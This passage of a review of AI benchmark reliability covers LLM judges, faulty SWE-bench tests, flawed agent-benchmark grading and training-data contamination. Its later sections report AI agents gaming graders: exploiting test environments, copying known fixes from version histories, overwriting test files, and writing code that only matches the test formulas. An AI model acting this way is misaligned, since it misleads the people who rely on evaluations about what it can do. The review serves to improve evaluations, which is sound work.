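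Two people checked 196 of the 250 questions from the first four benchmarks. They chose different labels for 56 of them (29%), and a third reviewer settled those disagreements. The reviewers saw a preliminary review by an AI model, which may have influenced them. On 13 HLE questions, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the model. If the third reviewer was wrong to drop all 13, and the model would have failed them all, its corrected score should be about 71%.

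For those four benchmarks, the team audited only the failures, which probably makes the corrected scores somewhat too high.

The CritPt result has a different weakness: its official answers are not public, so the auditors worked out their own, usually with one specialist per question, and were allowed to use AI tools. If a specialist and the model made the same mistake, the model's answer would be marked correct. However, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited questions even before the auditors repaired any of them. The choice of questions can't explain the difference from 32.3%, because that score amounts to fewer than 23 correct answers, which would be only about 40% of the 56 even if they were all among the audited questions. Most of the difference must come from the keys, the grader or the conditions of the run. Anthropic corrected CritPt separately and measured 88.4% for a newer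 model, Fable 5.1, which makes it less likely that the Yale result is a fluke.

### What HLE's judge may and may not do

The instructions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* tell HLE's judge not to solve the problem and to reject an answer if there is any inconsistency or ambiguity.

This rule is sensible because models of the judge's generation could not answer most of HLE's questions. A judge that tried to solve them might make a mistake and reject a correct response. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) includes a test in which five models marked physics answers without seeing a solution. In 13 cases, all five gave full marks to an answer that the human marker had given zero, and in nine they did the reverse.

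But a judge that follows the rule has to mark by the answer key even when the key is wrong, and the rule doesn't stop lucky guesses from earning marks. When the same five models received a false solution, they all gave no marks to five answers that the human had marked fully correct.

AI judges do not always mark against the reference answer they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models whether responses matched the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o judged 98.5% of responses correctly with the original references but only 49.8%, about chance, with randomly chosen wrong ones. It often rejected responses that matched a wrong reference because the reference contradicted what it had learned in training. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.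 GPT-5 did much better, falling only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

A judge model that ignores its instruction to follow the reference answer may make a score more accurate, because it can accept a right answer when the reference is wrong. But it can do this only on questions it can answer itself, so the score then depends partly on the judge's own knowledge. The effect should be small if most of the reference answers are right. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a hand check of 30 of a judge's verdicts that found one error, in which the judge had ignored the reference answer and relied on its own knowledge.

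### How accurate LLM judges are

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the most direct test of automatic marking on HLE. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 short-answer questions, and ten models compared its answers with the key. Varying the instructions and the amount of reasoning gave 60 versions of the judge, which were 96.5% accurate on average and 92.7% at worst. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference.

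These figures may be too favourable. When at least 90% of the judges agreed on a verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated it as correct, so any mistake that nearly all the judges made would not be counted. They marked only the remaining 47 answers by hand. On those, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

Judges with similar accuracy can produce different scores. With short instructions, 81% of the errors were false acceptances, but with long, detailed ones only 52% were. If a judge makes 21 errors in 600 answers and 81% are false acceptances, it wrongly accepts about 17 answers and wrongly rejects 4, which raises the score by roughly two percentage points. At 52%, the errors nearly cancel out.

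Whether a judge more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones also depends on the task. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, 60% to 65% of the best judges' errors were false acceptances, and their false rejections in mathematics often involved unusual notation. Feng and colleagues found the opposite on general-knowledge questions, where a judge that was given only the reference answers made 66 false rejections and 5 false acceptances in 624 answers. Most of the false rejections occurred because the list of reference answers was incomplete, which a better judge would not fix unless it could also consult other evidence.

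Rules and language-model judges can be combined. Huang and colleagues first checked answers with a rule-based program, then sent only the ones it rejected to a language model. This recovered about three percentage points of the correct answers, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. It also saves money because the model checks fewer answers.

### Favouritism and changing the judge

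Language models often favour their own answers when they judge open-ended work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers favoured its own to some extent, though the size of the effect depended on the method of measurement. One model, Terra, gave its own answers lower scores than other judges gave them, but still ranked them above 93.7% of its competitors' answers.

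Some of this preference may be justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that strong models often preferred their own responses because those responses were better. The models were most likely to favour their own wrong answers on questions they found difficult, and did so less when they reasoned at length before judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that can't solve a question may favour any plausible wrong answer. To measure favouritism, researchers therefore need to compare how often the judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers equally bad answers from a similar model.

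An answer key should leave less room for favouritism, because the judge only has to compare two answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study has one suspicious result: at least 96.6% of the errors made by Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash were false acceptances of answers from another Google model. But the test included no other model's answers, so the study can't show whether Gemini 3.7 Flash favours Google's models or is lenient with all models.

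Changing the judge also seems to matter less when there is an answer key. On *ProactBench* (2026), which tests how well models anticipate a user's needs in conversation, GPT-5.5 came first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but a Qwen model came first with judges from Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot. *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese financial certification exams, has answer keys that guide even the marking of essays. Its scores matched closely when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced GPT-5.1 as the judge.

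A newer or larger judge isn't always better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax's models. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next brought a reliable improvement. They also found that asking a judge several times and taking a vote adds little when its errors are correlated. If three judges were each wrong on 3.5% of answers, a majority vote would be wrong on only 0.4% if their errors were independent, but on 3.5% if they all made the same errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three different models, which should make shared errors less common.

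### Testing a grader before release

Many researchers use an LLM judge without checking it against human judgement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge made this check.

An easy way to test a grader is to submit the answer key, which should score 100%. The designer can then submit the same answers in equivalent forms, for example by factoring a formula, changing the units or using a different symbol. These rewritten answers would have exposed the fault in PRISM-Physics, whose grader gave zero to a four-part answer that was nearly identical to the key and differed mainly in details such as writing x(t) instead of x.

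The grader should also reject near misses, such as a wrong sign, a missing factor of two, or the right number with the wrong unit. Designers can find more near misses in the mistakes of strong models. On one HLE question about particle physics, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers. A careless judge might accept the answer because it contains the three correct numbers. Designers should test the grader on empty and nonsensical responses too, since Huang and colleagues found that strings of meaningless characters could fool the small language models they tested as graders.

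Invented cases can't show how often a grader will fail in practice, so people also need to mark a sample of real responses. The sample should include both accepted and rejected responses, some of them from strong models, whose answers tend to be harder to recognise. Thirty answers are too few, because one error in 30 gives an estimated error rate of 3%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. With 400 answers, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

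To save human labour, Feng and colleagues had people mark only 400 of the 998 answers they used to test their own grader. They selected all 167 answers on which the grader disagreed with any of three LLM judges, and a random 233 of the other 831. In the analysis, each of the 233 counted about 3.6 times, to represent the unmarked answers as well. Two people looked up the facts for each selected answer without seeing the references or the graders' verdicts, and a third settled their 44 disagreements. The researchers had fixed the grader and stored its scores before the marking began, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the human marks.

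If a fault still appears after release, designers can correct the grader and re-mark the stored responses without rerunning the models. Berriche and colleagues recommend storing the responses for this reason, along with the exact version of the judge and its instructions.

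## Marking code and agent tasks by running tests

Two correct repairs to the same program may share no lines of code, so graders run tests on the code instead of comparing its text with a reference answer. The best-known programming benchmarks use tests that people wrote for a different purpose.

### How SWE-bench marks a change

Users of an open-source project report a fault by opening an "issue" on the project's page. A programmer who fixes the fault submits a "pull request", a proposed change that the maintainers can merge into the official code. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, consists of merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, as Epoch AI explains. The model has no access to the tests or to the discussion in which the programmer and the maintainers settled the details.

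The hidden tests fall into two groups. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and must pass once the model has changed it. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards. A model that leaves the code alone passes all of the second group and none of the first, while a repair that breaks another feature can pass all of the first group but fail tests in the second. A change that fails any test in either group scores zero.

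A programmer who adds tests to a pull request has already written a fix and wants to confirm that it works. The tests don't need to accept other fixes, because nobody else is submitting one.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to remove the setting. The test requires the function to warn users of the removal in the exact words the maintainers agreed on, including the version in which it would happen. A model fails the test if it makes the setting work instead or words the warning differently.

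### Screening the tasks

To remove tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of them. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or 3 from even one developer. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. From the remaining 540 or so, it chose the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour.

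GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the screened version. Part of the increase came from the screened version having a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

OpenAI thought that its rule had probably removed some good tasks, but a rule like this can also let many faulty tasks through if the faults are common and hard to notice. If 60% of the original tasks had a serious fault and each developer noticed half of these, all three developers would miss one in eight of the faulty tasks, or 7.5% of all the tasks. Since only 31.7% of the tasks passed the screening, nearly a quarter of those that passed would be faulty. This calculation assumes that the developers miss faults independently. In practice they would tend to miss the same subtle faults, especially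 as some of the developers were new to the projects.

### Narrow and wide tests

By February 2026 the record on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were holding it back. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

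| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One of the narrow tests belongs to pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of a program's structure. The issue was a request for the diagrams to include type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation` to do part of this work. The issue doesn't mention this function, but the test file imports it by name. If a model gives its own function a different name, Python stops with an error before testing any diagrams.

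SymPy, an algebra library, provides an example of wide tests. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for every number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, it misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, such as when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. But the original pull request resolved three issues, and it also made the function work when p isn't prime. The tests cover all of these changes. A model given only the issue about the missing zero would also have to make the function solve problems such as x² = 4 with p = 15, which has the four solutions 2, 7, 8 and 13. OpenAI found that models often fixed the fault described in the issue but failed the tests for the other changes.

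The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, although o3 regularly solved those, so their tests accept at least some natural solutions. A model that failed only the 82 faulty tasks would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the published fixes in training. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

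Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for narrow and wide tests in all 500 tasks. They gave two AI models each issue and its tests, and asked whether every reasonable repair would pass. For 117 tasks, or 23%, both models' answer was no. Among tasks that people had already reviewed, the two models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those that were fine. The estimate is probably higher than OpenAI's partly because Aggarwal and Hu count a test as too strict if it would reject any reasonable repair, even one that few programmers would write. Still, the 30 leading submissions to the benchmark solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others.

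### Wrong changes that pass

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so its audit could reveal little about tests that accept bad work. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied such tests in *SWE-ABS*. They had a language model write tests for code that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote incorrect repairs that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The top 30 submissions had produced 11,041 changes that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these, about one in five, failed the new ones. The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

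Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected changes by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete repairs that handled the main case but missed others.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared test results with the judgement of project maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 of the original human-written fixes, without knowing which changes came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them years before. METR therefore adjusted the models' acceptance rates relative to this figure, so that 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores based on the maintainers' decisions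 were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic grader.

Many of these changes were not false acceptances. The maintainers rejected some for not fixing the fault or for breaking other code, but rejected others for clumsy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench's tests were never meant to check. A human programmer would also normally receive comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. Yu and colleagues' figure of one in five is a more useful estimate than METR's half of how often the grader is wrong about whether a change works.

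METR also found little sign of false rejections. The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change on only one task. This result is still compatible with OpenAI's audit. With only 27 tasks, the true share of tasks with false rejections could be almost 20%. A maintainer may also reject a working repair because of its style, and a narrow test doesn't cause a false rejection if the change was wrong anyway.

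### Why stricter and looser tests both cause errors

Adding a check to a set of tests can only reduce the number of programs that pass. If the task description specifies what the check requires, every correct solution will pass it. The difficulty comes from details the description leaves open, where a check can reject a correct solution.

Aggarwal and Hu give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. One of its form fields has separate boxes for the year, month and day, and it crashed when someone entered a very large number. The test requires the repaired field to return exactly "0-0-0" in this case, although the issue doesn't specify a return value. A repair that returns whatever the user typed stops the crash but fails the test. A looser test that only checked for a crash would accept this repair, but it would also accept one that silently replaced the user's entry with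 today's date.

Yu and colleagues had this problem when they made the tests stricter. They checked all 500 tasks and found that, for 53 of them, some of the new tests worked only with the original repair. They revised or removed those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the number of affected tasks does not show how many valid changes the new tests would reject. Even after the revision, those 53 tasks (11% of the benchmark) account for 501 of the 2,184 rejected changes (23%), so some of the new tests may still be too strict.

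Another example from Yu and colleagues is debatable. A Django task asks the model to change how the software passes a password to a database program. The original repair converts the password to text first, but the original tests use only passwords that are already text, so 25 AI changes without the conversion passed. The new test uses non-text values, such as a number, and rejects all 25. A careful programmer might have allowed for such values, but the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention them, so OpenAI's reviewers could reasonably have called the new test too wide.

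Aggarwal and Hu tried loosening tests instead. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests for the tasks they had flagged, removing any requirement that the issue didn't specify. The old code still had to fail the new tests, and the original repair had to pass them. Of 2,186 AI-written changes that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, 61% passed the rewritten tests. Each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

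Some of those changes were probably wrong. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that had seemed fair, 29% of the changes that had failed the original tests passed the loosened ones too. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them the changes that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. A loosened pylint test accepted any absolute file path that contained the tool's name, so a repair that returned the useless path "/tmp/pylint" would have passed. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the gains as upper limits.

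These two revisions move scores on the same benchmark in opposite directions. The stricter tests lowered the leading submissions' scores by 14.6 points on average, while the looser tests would raise them by 9 points at the median. A revision could in principle reduce both kinds of error, but only by replacing a bad check with a better one, and someone would have to decide what a correct repair must do.

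### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, of which 731 tasks are public. Some of the tasks would take a professional days. The designers kept tests from the projects' histories but gave the models more information by adding a list of requirements and a description of any functions the tests would call. Leading models scored below 45% at first. Other developers were also moving to the benchmark, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

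*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, used Claude to audit 100 random tasks. In many of them, the tests hardly checked the feature the model had to add. One task required that new users be able to join a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. The added requirements often went well beyond what the tests checked. In a task from the flipt project, the tests required a wrong answer. The original programmer had made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and had written tests to match. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so "is not one of" should return "true", but the test requires "false".

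In May 2026 the company Datacurve published an audit alongside DeepSWE, its own rival to the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. An AI judge then decided whether each change solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct changes 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE's tests.

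If both rates for SWE-bench Pro are percentages of all attempts, about a third of attempts were misgraded. But VentureBeat's wording suggests that the tests rejected 24% of correct changes and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. A model that correctly solved 70% of the tasks would then have about 19% of its attempts misgraded and would score 56%. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result, and 30 tasks are a small sample.

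OpenAI then carried out its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

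The faults included overly strict tests, requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, misleading instructions, and tests that checked too little. The engineers named inadequate tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents did so in 4.1%.

Scores on the public tasks had by then risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others. If the tests always rejected 24% of correct changes, a perfect programmer would score 76%, which is less than the model scored, so Datacurve's rate can't apply equally to every model. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests are inadequate, and a model can sometimes guess what a hidden test requires or find the original repair.

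In February, Scale AI announced on the code page for its *SWE-Bench Pro* that it had removed some tests, including outdated ones that required the year to be 2025. However, a reader of the blog post who had audited the whole benchmark reported a fault to the project and got no reply. Other researchers have since produced SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which revises 102 tasks, 75 of them because of narrow tests, according to Aggarwal and Hu. Aggarwal and Hu's own method flags 35% of the original public tasks for tests that are too strict, though they could not measure how often it wrongly flags a sound task on this benchmark.

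Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on Verified.

### Agents that change databases and websites

AI agents also book flights, edit websites and operate computers. The grader usually examines the state the agent leaves behind, such as the contents of a database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for such benchmarks based on two conditions they should meet. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the agent passes the check if and only if it has completed the task.

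They assessed ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Some of the faults had a large effect:

| Benchmark | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | Test inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Websites changed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser | One agent's score on those 46 tasks 28 points too low |
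| τ-bench (airline customer service) | On impossible requests, an unchanged database counted as success | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents could overwrite the test files | An agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | A command in the database's log counted as an attack even if it never ran | Scores 32.5 points too high |

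KernelBench compares a model's program with a reference program on random inputs, which works only if the inputs expose mistakes. For example, ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces every negative number with zero. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

The airline tasks in τ-bench include requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The right response leaves the database unchanged, but so does doing nothing. An agent that does nothing therefore passes these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set, while an agent based on GPT-4o that tried to help the customers scored only 35%. A designer could have discovered this in minutes by running an agent that returns empty replies. Fixing it would require the grader to also check whether the agent told the customer why it was refusing.

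Some OSWorld tasks used live websites. The checks for these tasks looked for particular elements of a web page, and stopped working when the sites' owners redesigned them. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment when a benchmark is released, and supplying a program that completes each task automatically. If the program can no longer complete a task, that task is probably broken.

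### Passing without doing the task

Agents sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the work it was supposed to check, which researchers call reward hacking. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on 20 very long programming tasks, with attempts averaging 27 million tokens (word fragments). In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to exploit the grader or the environment to avoid the intended work.

This figure includes attempts that failed, so it isn't a rate of false acceptance. It also comes from unusually long and difficult tasks, of which the agents solved fewer than 30%. Agents may try to cheat less often on easier tasks, because they are more likely to find an honest solution.

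Some agents found the answer in the test environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models had copied repairs from the projects' version histories. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a new model, still includes a SWE-bench Pro score, but the model's developers first changed the official environment so that agents could not find the repairs this way.

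A program can also pass because the tests cover too few cases. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a task that required agents to write a fluid simulator. Such programs normally divide space into a grid and calculate the flow from point to point. The task's specification included exact formulas for the test cases, and one agent wrote a 134-line program with no grid that just evaluated those formulas. It passed every check after the researchers renamed one of its outputs.

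The same researchers found 28 defects in their graders, of which 24 caused false rejections and two caused false acceptances. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. The imbalance may exist partly because people might investigate when a strong model fails a task but seldom do when it passes.

Designers can look for shortcuts by hiding some tests from the agent. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between an agent's results on the tests used to guide its work and its results on hidden tests that combine the same features in new ways. A large gap suggests that the agent wrote code to pass the tests it was given rather than to meet the specification. The program may still be incorrect when the gap is small, because the hidden tests are also limited in number.

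### Writing tests for the purpose

Designers can avoid many of these problems by writing tests specifically for the benchmark. DeepSWE has 113 original tasks, each with a program that checks the solution's observable behaviour, as Epoch AI explains. A solution can therefore pass regardless of how its code is divided into functions or what they are named. Datacurve's own audit found very few errors in these tests, but the benchmark is much smaller than SWE-bench Pro.

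*Multi-step SWE* (2026) takes the instructions and the tests from the same material where possible. For example, if the task is to build an interpreter for the programming language Lua, the official Lua test suite can check the result. For a database engine, the grader can compare its output with that of SQLite, an established engine. The tests use the program only through its commands, network messages or files. Some shortcuts are still possible. In one task, a model could pass a check for outdated functions by switching off the warnings about them, so the designers made the grader record the warnings inside the running program. The approach also requires a detailed standard or an existing program, and most bugs that users report on GitHub have neither.

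An LLM judge can recognise a valid repair that differs from the original, but it can't supply requirements missing from the task description. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) built benchmarks from code changes at Meta and had GPT-5.5 compare each agent's change with the Meta engineers' own. Specialists checked 58 of its verdicts and considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. All five were false rejections on tasks whose descriptions left out details in the engineers' version, such as the priority of certain items. When the judge saw only the task description and the agent's change, it passed at least 90% of every model's work.

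## Keeping answers away from the models

An item with a sound key and a reliable grader can still mislead if the model has already seen the answer. Answers can reach a model by three routes:

1. Training on the items. A web crawler collects a page with the benchmark's questions and answers, and a developer includes the page in the training data.
2. Training on the sources. The benchmark itself may never have leaked, but the model has read the material it came from, such as the case reports behind a set of medical questions.
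3. Looking up the answer during the test. An agent finds it on the web or in the files it has been given to work with.

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when a model's training data includes its items or answers, and some now also use the term when a model looks up answers during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks by the defence each one defeats, and concludes that keeping a benchmark secret prevents only training on its items. If secret questions are based on published case reports, a model trained on those reports may still have learned the answers.

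Models can get the answers to SWE-bench Verified in all three ways. The tasks and their solutions are public, the projects they come from are commonly used as training data, and later versions of each project contain the fix.

### Probing models for memorised repairs

OpenAI's February 2026 paper withdrawing support for SWE-bench Verified also reported a test of how much of the benchmark models had memorized. For each task, GPT-5 questioned three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, original repair and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to extract as much memorized information as it could, and after each reply it could change its approach or supply the opening words of the next reply.

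After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had emerged, from "none" to "strong". GPT-5's questions might have revealed the repair, so a second judge checked the cases rated "strong" for this, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced details of original repairs word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash described a fault in Django's username check and gave the exact correction, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in a search pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that programmers had changed in an astronomy library and quoted a comment from the code. Given part of a sentence about a missing username, GPT-5.2 produced the line the programmers had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention.

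OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the probe doesn't show how much of the benchmark the models had memorised. A model that can recall a fix when questioned also may not use it when solving the task. However, one Django task shows how such knowledge can help. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. A programmer who wrote working code but gave the parameter another name would fail. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that there was an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's release notes list it under version 4.1.

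Removing every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would not have prevented this, because the model could have learned the name from the release notes alone. The leak matters more because the test is faulty, so a model that remembers the name can pass where a better programmer would not. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months. The model may have solved some of them by luck or good guesses.

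Other evidence suggests that memorization helps models on SWE-bench in general. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding that models recalled the locations of files in SWE-bench up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for files outside it. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated the results of leading submissions without the tasks it considered contaminated. The submissions' success rates fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in other programming languages.

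### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found more direct evidence of training on items. It tested four base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained to follow instructions. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a question. This study did the same but let the model keep writing after its answer. It counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the full item and its reference answer when that item was not in the prompt.

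Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 35% of GPQA. One of the recited problems included the original's misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA.

The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four, while DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points. The lower figure probably understates ERNIE's ability, since a model can recite a question that it could also have solved. The published figures show how it did on the items it didn't recite:

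| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Score on the other items (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the remaining items. It may have been able to solve most of the leaked items without training on them, or it may have been trained on the others too, even though it couldn't reproduce them exactly. Either way, its original scores are poor evidence of what it can do with unfamiliar questions.

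Hidden tests can leak too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examined Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. One task asks for a tune harmonised in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included the permitted range of each of the four voices, which is in the hidden test but not in the instructions. A model could guess these ranges from any harmony textbook, but Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one hidden requirement on 34 of 66 tasks, according to an AI judge, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Guessing is a less likely explanation for a result in an earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, who changed a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule and found that the model kept following the old rule.

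### Marker strings and encrypted files

The easiest defence is a canary string, a long random sequence that the designer puts in every file of the benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Outsiders can also ask a model to complete the string. If it can, it was probably trained on at least one of the files.

This works only if developers filter their data and every copy keeps the string. People who discuss a question on a forum usually leave the string out. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that new benchmarks spread quickly to other repositories, forums and derived datasets, which makes them hard to exclude reliably.

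OpenAI also recommends password protection. An encrypted file is useless to a crawler even if the password is on the same page, and researchers can open it in a few seconds. But anyone who has opened the file can post the contents elsewhere. The same is true of "gated" datasets, which users must request access to. Han, Mankikar and colleagues found in *Search-Time Data Contamination* that agents were getting HLE answers from an open copy that a third party had uploaded.

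### New items and variants

Developers cannot have trained a model on an item that didn't exist when they collected their data. Comparing a model's scores on old and new items can therefore reveal contamination. In one early test, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. But new items are soon old enough to appear in training data. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, which requires a team to keep writing them, and scores from different months are comparable only after someone has adjusted for differences in difficulty. New items may also be based on old sources, like the questions from case reports.

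Varying existing items takes less work. The answer to one mathematics problem above, the number of regions formed by joining 100 points on a circle, is 3,926,176. With 90 points, it is 2,559,196. A model that had memorised the first number would fail the altered problem, but one that had memorised the formula would pass without having to work it out. Angulo and colleagues treat such familiarity with a type of question as a separate kind of contamination. They recommend deciding on the changes before the test and reporting scores on both the original and the altered items.

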